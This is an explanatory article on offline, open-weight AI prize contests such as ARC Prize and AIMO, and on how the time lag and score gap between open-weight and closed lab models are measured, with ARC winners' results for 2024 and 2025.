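# Open-weight prize entries as a measure of how far AI capability spreads behind the leading labs

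## What is a contest-legal entry, and why might it trail the leading labs?

Some AI prizes go only to systems that run offline and within fixed limits on hardware and time, and whose makers publish the code. A contest-legal entry is a system that meets these rules. The best-known prizes of this kind are the ARC Prize, for visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning, and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), for olympiad-style mathematics. Contestants cannot enter the strongest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because those models run on the companies' servers and customers use them over the internet. Contestants usually build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

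Entries of this kind have often scored well below the labs' systems. *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers' technical report (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), gives the winning score in that year's contest as 24.03%, for $0.20 of computing per task. The contest closed on 3 November 2025, and by the end of the year the organisers had also verified a score of 54% on the same benchmark, at $31 per task, for a system that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

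There are two claims to test about a gap like this, and either could be true without the other. The diffusion claim is that the gap measures how long a capability takes to spread from the few developers who first had it to many others. Prize results would then be a lagging indicator, meaning they change after the thing they track. The lower-bound claim is that a prize score shows the minimum AI can do, but not how much better the frontier is (the most capable systems in existence at that date, released or not).

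The thirty points between 24% and 54% are a score gap, the difference between two systems on one test at about the same date. The diffusion claim depends on a time lag, the time between the first frontier system reaching a given score and the first contest-legal entry reaching it. If a lab system first passed 50% in January and an entry first did so in October, the lag at 50% would be nine months; if the entry got there first, the lag would be negative. A large score gap can occur with a short lag when scores are rising quickly, and they rose very quickly on ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 test. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that the next year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, again with a system that runs offline.

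### Open weights and the two kinds of compute

Training sets the very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that make up a language model. Inference is the computation the trained model does to answer a problem. Both use computing power, but a contest's compute cap limits the hardware and hours available for inference on the hidden problems and seldom limits training done beforehand.

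Fine-tuning sits between the two. A team takes a model that somebody else has trained and trains it further on narrower material, such as thousands of grid puzzles. Open weights make this possible because the team can change the model's parameters. Most fine-tuning happens before the contest's clock starts. Some entries also fine-tune while the clock is running, on the worked examples that come with each hidden task, and this counts against the cap. Chollet and colleagues credit this technique, called test-time training, with the top scores in both 2024 and 2025.

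An open-weight model can still have secret training data. Fully open models also come with their training data and training code. In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a separate contest that admits only base models from three fully open families, OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus. Most of the contests discussed here require less openness.

### What the tests ask for

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Each task typically shows three pairs of grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to produce the matching output, cell by cell. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Every task follows a different rule, and none needs language or factual knowledge. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, but its rules are harder to infer. The organisers tested each of its tasks on two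 to ten members of the public and kept only the tasks that at least two people solved.

According to *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, ARC Prize's official page for the 2026 track, a system submits two attempts at each output grid. It gets the point if either attempt matches exactly, with no credit for a partly correct grid.

ARC-AGI-3, new in 2026, replaces the grids with games. ARC Prize describes them as unfamiliar, video-game-like environments in which the player has to act to find out what the goal is and how to reach it. Players score higher if they explore efficiently. A system may need hundreds of decisions to get through a game, so the speed of the underlying model matters much more than it does for a single grid.

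AIMO uses mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a computer can mark without reading the reasoning. XTX Markets' *The Progress Prize*, the sponsor's page for the first contest in 2024, puts the problems at the level of intermediate high-school competitions, below the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). By the third contest, the problems were at IMO level. The numerical format also lets a system attempt a problem several times and submit its most common answer, which would not work for written proofs.

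The Konwinski Prize, or K Prize, tests how well AI systems fix software bugs. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, based it on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a system gets a real bug report from a public GitHub repository and has to fix the code. Konwinski (2024) offered $1 million to the first open-source AI to pass 90% on a version free of contamination, meaning that neither the test problems nor their solutions were in the model's training data.

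### How Kaggle scores an entry

All of these contests run on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. A team's entry is a notebook, a document of runnable code, together with any model files it needs. According to ARC Prize, Kaggle runs the notebook twice. The first run checks that the code executes without errors. The second starts when the team formally submits the notebook, and it uses the hidden problems to produce the score. The machine has no internet connection, so the code cannot send the problems out or get outside help, and the team learns only its score.

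A contest normally has two sets of hidden problems, each with its own leaderboard. The public leaderboard changes throughout the contest and shows teams how they are doing, while the private leaderboard decides the prizes. According to *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), the second AIMO contest had 110 problems. The organisers published ten as samples and divided the rest between the two leaderboards. The winners solved 34 of the 50 private problems.

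Contests keep a private leaderboard because repeated submission inflates scores on the public one. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) ran one unchanged system 21 times in the third AIMO contest. Its scores varied by chance alone from 34 to 42 out of 50, with a mean of 39.3. Nitarach put the probability of scoring 42 or more in any single run at about 5.6%. At that rate, a team that submitted the same system 42 times, as many submissions as Nitarach had, would have roughly a 90% chance of scoring at least 42 once. A high place on a public leaderboard during a contest is therefore weaker evidence than a final private score. Contests also limit how many submissions a team can enter for final judging. The rules of an earlier Kaggle competition, which HeroX reproduces, allowed at most two.

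In its 2025 and 2026 contests, ARC Prize based the public standings on tasks it calls "semi-private" and the final ranking on tasks it calls "private". ARC-AGI-2 has 120 of each.

The semi-private set exists largely because of the labs. Testing a closed model requires sending the problems to its developer's servers. The developer could in principle store them and train on them, and after that a high score would mean little. ARC Prize accepts this risk for the semi-private tasks. It asks the labs to agree to keep no data, releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, and monitors whether scores on the semi-private tasks move closer to scores on the public ones. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set. Lab models are therefore scored on the semi-private set and prize winners get their final scores on the private set, so the 24% and 54% above also come from different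 tasks.

A contest can keep its tasks secret without banning lab models. In the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence's contest between AI models, each organisation runs its own model and sends in the solutions. The organisers release each set of tasks when the matching student round begins, so the tasks need to stay secret only until then (IOAI, *AI Models Track Rules Format*, 2026). The K Prize went further and used problems that did not yet exist. In *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, Konwinski (2025) wrote that collection of the test problems would begin only after the 616 teams had submitted their systems.

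The exclusion of closed models is partly a policy choice. Semafor reported that Konwinski restricted the prize money to open models to encourage independent developers. According to the TechCrunch article *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, he agreed after those results that the big labs' largest models would have scored differently, and he was pleased that limited offline compute "favors smaller and open models". ARC Prize also gives open-source progress as a purpose of its contest. A prize meant to favour small open systems is an awkward way to compare them with large closed ones.

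### The rules, contest by contest

The table gives the main terms for seven contests. None of them allowed internet access while the hidden problems were being scored.

| Contest | Hardware and time for the hidden problems | Models allowed | Duty to publish | Score condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize 2024 (ARC-AGI-1) | Half the compute of 2025 | Offline only | To receive prize money | 85% for the grand prize | ARC Prize |
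| ARC Prize 2025 (ARC-AGI-2) | Four L4 GPUs, worth about $50; 12 hours | Offline; freely available pretrained models | Before seeing the private score | 85% for the grand prize | ARC Prize |
| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-2 track | Kaggle's limits for the track | Offline; parts by others need an open licence | Before seeing the private score | 85% for a $150,000 bonus | ARC Prize |
| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-3 track | RTX Pro 6000 GPU | Offline; parts by others need an open licence | Before seeing the private score | Top scores at the close; milestone prizes in June and September | ARC Prize |
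| AIMO2 (2025) | Four L4 GPUs, 96 GB in all; 5 hours | Offline only | Required of winners | 47 of 50 for the largest prize | *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* |
| AIMO3 (2026) | One H100 GPU with 80 GB; 5 hours for 50 problems | Offline only | Required of winners | 47 of 50 for the largest prize | Nitarach |
| Konwinski Prize, round 1 (2025) | Limited compute on Kaggle | Open models | Open source | 90% for $1 million | Konwinski |

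A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and its memory limits which models a team can use. Nitarach's entry in AIMO3 ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 117 billion parameters. The compressed weights took up about 75 of the 80 gigabytes on its H100 GPU, leaving five for the working memory of eight parallel attempts. A much larger model would not have fitted. A contributor to a Lean community forum thread, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), likewise put the ceiling at roughly the size of gpt-oss-120b. Time was also limited. After setting aside a reserve, Nitarach had 17,100 seconds for 50 problems, or less than six minutes each.

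In ARC-AGI-3, speed was the tighter limit. ARC Prize's *GPT OSS on Kaggle* gives contestants a working template for running the same model on the contest's hardware, but warns that the model runs too slowly there to make every decision in a game.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the $50 for ARC Prize 2025 as a budget for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task, but the organisers report $0.20 per task for the winner. The figures probably differ because one Kaggle run covers both the semi-private and private tasks. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe their program working through all 240 tasks on the contest's machines, and $50 spread over 240 tasks is about $0.21 each. *ARC Prize 2025*, an events-site listing for the contest, gives the twelve-hour limit and says that entrants may use freely available data and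 pretrained models.

Lab systems face a much looser limit, since the same leaderboard shows any system that costs less than $10,000 to run, two hundred times the contest budget. Poetiq's system, at $31 per task, would need about $3,700 for 120 tasks. Runs on ARC-AGI-3 can cost even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a run in September 2026 that cost $26,000.

In 2024, a team could see its final ARC score before deciding whether the prize was worth giving its method away. Since 2025, teams have had to publish before seeing that score. They must release their own work on terms close to the public domain, and anything they use from others must have a licence that permits public sharing. On a plain reading, this licence rule would exclude a closed model even if its owner offered to hand over the files.

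A high score was not always enough to win the largest prize. An early version of the 2026 terms on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page offered up to $425,000 for the top score on that track. The organisers later changed this to a $275,000 grand prize for the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria, with separate prize money for high scores.

A contest entry can only use models available by the entry deadline. ARC Prize closed to entries on 3 November 2025 and 2 November 2026, and the first round of the K Prize closed by 12 March 2025. Entries cannot change after the deadline, but the labs keep releasing models. Comparing a prize winner with the models the labs offer when the results come out therefore adds the weeks or months since the deadline to the apparent gap.

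### What the rules do not limit

None of the rules in the table caps the computing power that a team uses for training before it submits. The LLM Efficiency Challenge did set such a limit, requiring that fine-tuning take less than 24 hours on a single graphics card. Entrants also had to make the whole process reproducible from the starting model onwards. ARC Prize and AIMO cap only the final run, so the $0.20 per task for the 2025 ARC winner covers answering the tasks but not the cost of preparing the system.

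Most of the work can happen before submission. The 2025 winners were a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which explains that long chains of reasoning and tool use could not fit into Kaggle's running time. The team instead did the heavy reasoning beforehand and used it to produce synthetic data (machine-made practice puzzles) to train a smaller model. By Nitarach's account, the AIMO2 winners prepared 540,000 training problems. The cap does not apply during preparation, so the model that generates the practice material can be far too large to run in the contest. The entry may then gain some of the large model's abilities through its training data.

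The rules also don't limit how many people work on an entry. ARC Prize 2025 accepted teams of any size. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how the company's AIMO2 team worked in relay: members in the United States submitted each evening, and colleagues in Armenia, Finland, Germany and Northern Ireland took over in the morning. Nitarach entered AIMO3 with a downloaded model and did no training. Both entries were contest-legal and had the same five hours on Kaggle's machines, but the resources behind them otherwise had little in common.

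## How is the time lag between open and closed models calculated?

Both the score gap and the time lag have simple formulas. Let S_F(t) be the highest score that any frontier system has reached by date t, and S_B(t) the highest score in the class that may be following, such as open-weight models or contest-legal entries. The score gap at date t is

G(t) = S_F(t) − S_B(t)

Let T_F(s) be the first date on which a frontier system scored s or higher, and T_B(s) the first date on which a system in the following class did. The time lag at score s is

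L(s) = T_B(s) − T_F(s)

The time lag between open-weight models and closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, can be read from a chart with dates along the bottom, scores up the side and a line for each group. The horizontal distance between the lines is the time lag, and the vertical distance is the score gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured both in October 2025.

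The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| Month | Best frontier score | Best follower score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 6 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 9 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 18 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The follower reaches 30% in month 6, three months after the frontier, and 70% in month 18, nine months after the frontier. Between month 6 and month 18, the score gap falls from 30 points to 10, while the lag triples. This is because the frontier improved quickly at first and then slowed, as often happens when scores approach the top of a scale.

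If the frontier improves at a steady rate, the score gap is roughly that rate multiplied by the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's work on the subject, includes a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. At a steady 5.2 points a month, that lag corresponds to a gap of about 36 points. On a test where the frontier had almost stopped improving, the same lag might correspond to a gap of two or three points.

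### Choices that change the answer

Each score level has its own lag, so an overall estimate depends on which levels it includes. In the example, measuring the lag at every ten points from 30% to 70% gives 3, 3, 12, 12 and 9 months, an average of 7.8. Both 12-month lags come from the same pair of systems, because the frontier jumped from 30% to 60% in month 6 and the follower from 40% to 70% in month 18. Counting that pair once lowers the average to 6.75 months.

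Very low scores cause a different problem, because small differences between them are mostly noise. A June 2026 calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counted only open-weight models that had beaten every earlier one, 23 out of 324. Solar Mini, an early model, scored high enough to qualify, but yaroslavvb dropped it because the index ranked it above models of the time that were in fact stronger.

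The calculated lag depends on the dates chosen as well as the performance level. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available online on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the lag on the day the weights came out as 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same score. Counting to the October launch instead gives 52 days. Raschka's headline figure is 93 days because it counts to 3 December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model.

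All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. For a contest team, the relevant date is when the weights were released, because a model that runs only on Moonshot's servers is no more useful on Kaggle than a closed American one. The 93-day figure grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so an estimate averaged over every day will usually be higher than one taken only on release days.

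The lag starts on the date when the frontier first reached the score. Published estimates use only public models for this date, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had had access to a model of that name since 24 February, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Using the earlier date would add six weeks to any lag measured against that model, but scaling01 was not certain that it was the same version and used the April date.

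Estimates also differ in how they treat near-ties. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the older closed model is not significantly better. Under this rule, DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, caught up with GPT-4, which had 126, after about 14 months. For its May 2026 update, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. This gave an average lag of four months, compared with six when the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher.

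The same issue explains a disagreement about Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI treats the model as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, although Llama scored 128 and Claude scored 130. Raschka uses a different index, makes no allowance for ties, and puts Llama 71 days behind.

### One test or an index

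A single test is easy to interpret but covers a narrow skill. An index combines many tests, so its result depends on how it combines them. Two indexes appear in most estimates of the lag. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks it has chosen. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability at the same time.

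In the ECI, every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the predicted score changes around that point. Fitting all the models and benchmarks together gives each model a single capability estimate, even if it has taken only some of the tests. Success on a hard benchmark raises that estimate more than success on an easy one.

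Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, shows how much the choice of index matters. scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. The estimates are ranges because no closed model had exactly the same score. On the ECI, Kimi K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, and those two dates set the ends of the range. Fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' models, instead of comparing individual releases, lengthened the estimates to 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 months on the ECI. scaling01 prefers the ECI partly because tests of AI agents and short coding problems, areas where Chinese developers have concentrated their effort, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index.

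An index can also become misleading as its tests age. Benchmarks that separate the best models of 2026 barely distinguish between models from 2023, nearly all of which fail them, and the old benchmarks are too easy for current models. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore uses a different set of four benchmarks for each era and sets the best result in each to 100. On this index, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 against 95.5, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. On yaroslavvb's chart, which applies the hard benchmarks of 2026 to every year, DeepSeek V3 only equalled the older Claude 3 Opus and was 9.8 months behind. That is the widest lag on the chart, and part of it comes from judging a 2024 model by 2026 tests.

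### Looking backward, looking forward, and censoring

Nearly all published lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the frontier reached the level of today's best open-weight model. A policymaker who wants to know how soon today's best capabilities will be freely downloadable needs the forward-looking lag, which is the time from a frontier release today to the first open-weight model that matches it. Nobody can observe that lag until the match happens, so any current figure has to be a forecast.

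Backward-looking and projected lags can differ widely. For Kimi K3, scaling01's backward-looking lag on the ECI was about five months. Projecting the trends of Moonshot and of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, scaling01 expected each to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview between eight and nine months after that model's April launch. A projection from all the Chinese frontier models together gave eleven months.

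Forecasts of this type have a mixed record. Dborin based the prediction in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* on the same sort of comparison, looking at when closed models had been at the open models' level. On the predicted date, the best open-weight model had 337 points in Raschka's figures, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

Averages of past lags also tend to be too low, because they include a lag only once the follower has reached the score in question. Long lags are more likely to be left out because they take longer to end, a problem statisticians call censoring. Suppose that in the invented example the follower has still not reached 80% by month 36. The lag at 80% is then at least 18 months, but the 6.75-month average omits it. Including it at 18 months raises the average to nine months, and the true figure could be higher.

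Censoring affects current estimates too. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 160 points, while the closed frontier had reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, had scored 162. By mid-October the lag at 162 had therefore lasted almost six months, and it was still growing, as were the lags at the levels between 162 and 171.

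Backward-looking lags can still be compared over time if each one is dated to when the follower caught up, because every date then excludes the unfinished lags in the same way. But a three-month backward-looking lag doesn't mean that the newest closed model will have an open equivalent three months from now. yaroslavvb makes a similar distinction about GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model only 3.4 months older but scored 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60.

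### What the current estimates say

| Source and date | Test | How the lag is counted | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | Average over score levels since January 2023, with near-ties counted as caught up | 3.5 months, rounded to 3 in the headline |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | Average over days from January to May 2026, with near-ties counted as caught up | 4 months |
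| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Best open-weight model, from its release date | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | IKEA furniture assembly, 60 photos | Overall comparison with closed models | About 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | Closed models scoring just above and below the best open one | 6 to 7 months |
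| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Age of the best open-weight model's level on 3 December | 93 days |

The general indexes give a lag of three to four months, and the more specialised tests give about twice that. The furniture result is the least certain because it comes from 60 photos of three builds, so each photo changes the score by 1.7 percentage points. Barry reported the cybersecurity estimate on 16 October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, but Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores behind it rest on only a few tests.

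The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag on its own cybersecurity tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few tests of that kind, and AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

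It is less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking than how large it is. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four between its two estimates, but four months falls within the first estimate's 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI had changed both the period it covered and the way it averaged. The score gap barely changed, from 7 points to 8. AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. yaroslavvb's chart also shows a fall, from almost ten months in late 2024 to between two and three and a half. Different tests and counting rules could produce all of these results even if the speed at which capabilities spread had not changed.

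The lag also depends on which countries' models are counted. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model on the same date, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a contest restricted to American models would have started from a capability level about three months older.

### Why private tests show longer lags

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks used score thresholds, usually five points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open-weight model reaching it. This produced about 110 usable lags. Open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the eight private benchmarks, whose problems are not publicly available, and four to six months behind on the nine public ones, whose problems anyone can download.

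The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests. Test questions can get into the training data, by accident or otherwise. Even without that, a developer can try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best public scores. Either practice raises the public score by more than it improves performance on unfamiliar problems.

Tuning to public benchmarks shortens the measured lag only if the followers do more of it than the leaders. If both groups gained equally from it, both would reach each score sooner and the time between them would hardly change. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do tune more heavily, and lists this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low. Kimi K3's scores fit this pattern. It was less than two months behind on the Intelligence Index, but it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of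 difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

Other causes are possible, and some would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. Evaluators who want to keep their problems secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies instead of the developers' own services, and a faulty installation can lower the score unnoticed. Some private tests have also been exposed to the leading labs. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and ARC Prize sends its semi-private tasks to the labs' servers when it tests closed models. If closed models gained from that exposure, they passed the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have. All three benchmarks in the comparison's "reasoning" category were also private, so it is hard to tell whether the longer lags come from the subject matter or from the tests being private.

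Even with these doubts, the private figure is the better guide to prize contests, because contestants also face hidden problems. An open-weight model whose reputation rests partly on public benchmarks can do worse than expected on Kaggle. A team that chose its starting model from a public leaderboard would then trail lab systems by more than the three or four months suggested by the general indexes.

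### Which models these figures describe

All of these estimates track the best open-weight model of any size, which contest teams can seldom use. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to scaling01, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. In the third AIMO contest, gpt-oss-120b took up 75 of the graphics card's 80 gigabytes. With the same degree of compression, Kimi K3's weights alone would need about 1,800 gigabytes, or more than twenty such cards.

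Epoch AI's data from May 2026 give a rough idea of how much the size limit lowers capability. gpt-oss-120b had an ECI score of about 141, and Moonshot's much newer Kimi K2.6 had about 152. That 11-point difference between two open-weight models is larger than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models. OpenAI's closed model o3-mini, released at the end of January 2025, scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b. So by late May 2026, closed models had reached gpt-oss-120b's level about sixteen months earlier, while the average lag for the best open-weight models was four months.

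The sixteen-month lag is a rough estimate. The score of gpt-oss-120b has a wide margin of error, from 135 to 148. Newer small models, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, had no score on the index, so teams may have had a better model available. Contest teams can also fine-tune a small model until it beats much larger ones at one type of problem, which a general index would not show.

A prize entry can use a model only if the model fits on the contest hardware and its weights are released before entries close. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, two days after ARC Prize 2026 closed to entries. Raschka bases the open-weight lag for December on this model, but it came out too late for any entry in that year's contest to use.

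## How far behind lab systems were the ARC Prize entries?

In 2024 and 2025, the winning ARC Prize entries reached their scores a few weeks before any unmodified lab model did. In 2026, the ARC-AGI-2 winner was about four months behind the lab models. The ARC-AGI-3 winner was either two months behind or a week ahead, depending on the harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its state and runs its tools.

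The table gives these lags in days. A negative lag means the entry came first. The lags are counted to the deadline, the latest date an entry could have reached its score, except in the last column, which counts to the day of the results.

| Contest | Winning score | First unmodified lab model at that level | Lag at the deadline | Lag at the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | OpenAI's o3-preview, 20 December 2024 | −39 | −14 |
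| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | −15 | 17 |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | 116 | 148 |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3, labs' preferred harness | 72.56% | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 2 September 2026 | 61 | 93 |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 72.56% | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | −7 | 25 |

The lab dates are when each system was publicly released or announced. Labs have their models before then, so any of these lags could be longer than shown, and the negative ones could be positive.

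### 2024: ahead of the public models

The first ARC Prize used ARC-AGI-1. It closed to entries on 11 November 2024 and named its winners on 6 December. A team of three called the ARChitects won with 53.5% on the private set, using a system that cost roughly 20 to 25 cents per task to run. They built it on Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, an open-weight model from NVIDIA with 8 billion parameters.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes the method, which later winners copied. The team first fine-tuned the model to write out answer grids as text. During the contest, the system used test-time training on each hidden task. It then searched for possible answers by extending one partial answer at a time and dropping any whose probability fell below a cut-off. To choose among the candidates, it rotated and reflected the puzzle and checked the probability the model assigned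 to each candidate in each version. A correct answer should be probable in every version, unlike many wrong answers that are probable in one.

Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it did not publish its code. The official winning score was thus two points below the best score by an offline system.

The publicly available lab models of the time were much weaker on these puzzles. In the organisers' tests on the semi-private set, GPT-4o scored 5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14%, and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 18%. Outside programmers scored much higher with the same models by building a search around them. Ryan Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's score to 43% by having it write many Python programs for each task and keeping those that reproduced the worked examples. In December, Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% with a search built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, level with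 the ARChitects. The contest rules excluded both systems because they called lab models over the internet.

OpenAI overtook all of them on 20 December with o3-preview. It scored 75.7% in one run and 87.5% in a second that used 172 times as much computing. The organisers later estimated that the cheaper run cost about $200 per task, roughly a thousand times what the ARChitects spent. OpenAI had also trained the model on public ARC puzzles.

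o3-preview was an announcement, and OpenAI never sold that version. The o3 it released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, about the same as the ARChitects. Someone who wanted to solve ARC puzzles with an ordinary lab model thus had to wait about five months after the contest deadline to do as well as the prize entry. This is the longest lead that any ARC winner has had, and it was a lead over the public frontier only. OpenAI must have had o3-preview running before it could send the model for testing, and if it already had a version above 53.5% by 11 November, the entry never led the frontier at all.

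### 2025: most of the gap opened after the deadline

Prize entries and lab systems both lost nearly all their points when the test changed to ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects' 2024 system scored about 3% on the new test, and o3-preview about 4%.

The 2025 winner, NVARC, consisted of two NVIDIA employees, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. Nguyen and Trinh report that NVARC kept the ARChitects' design but used a smaller base model, a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 with at most 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on 3.26 million examples, many of them altered copies of the same puzzles. They then retrained it on each hidden task using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This makes the retraining fast enough to repeat for every puzzle.

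ARC Prize (2025) adds that the entry also drew on the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of 7 million parameters that revises its answer up to 16 times. The network alone scores about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper describing it won the contest's main paper award. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. They had replaced their language model with a masked-diffusion model, which fills in the blank cells of a grid in any order and can correct them later.

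NVARC's 24.03% looks poor beside the lab scores in the announcement of the results, which came on 5 December. But Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, both after the contest had closed on the 3rd. Poetiq built its system on Gemini 3 Pro, so the 54% came later still. Putting the systems in order of date gives a different picture:

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
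|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Pang's search, built on xAI's Grok 4 | September 2025 | 26.0% | About $4 |
| Jeremy Berman's search, built on Grok 4 | September 2025 | 29.4% | About $30 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 18.3% | Over $7 |
| NVARC | By 3 November 2025 | 24.03% private, 27.64% semi-private | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
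| Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | By 5 December 2025 | 54% | About $30 |

On the day the contest closed, NVARC scored higher than every unmodified lab model and cost less than a thirtieth as much to run as GPT-5 Pro. The entire thirty-point gap between NVARC and Poetiq opened in the following month.

Berman and Pang had passed NVARC's score about seven weeks before the deadline by building searches around a lab model. Berman's program wrote possible rules in English, tested them on the worked examples and improved the most promising ones. Pang's did the same with Python code, and saved useful pieces of code for later puzzles. If the frontier includes the best system anyone had built on a lab model, NVARC was about seven weeks behind it in 2025, but if it includes only the models as the labs sold them, NVARC was two weeks ahead. The first definition fits the contest better, since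 NVARC had also built a lot around its model, though it allows systems that cost 20 to 150 times as much per task as NVARC's.

NVARC's semi-private score is fairer to compare with a lab score than its private score, because the contest's live standings and ARC Prize's own leaderboard use the same 120 tasks (*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, 2026). ARC Prize's list of 2025 high scores includes three other prize-winning teams, all of which scored lower on the private set than on the semi-private set. The ARChitects fell from 16.94% to 16.53%, MindsAI from 15.42% to 12.64%, and Guillermo Barbadillo from 11.94% to 6.53%. The average drop across the four teams, including NVARC, was three percentage points.

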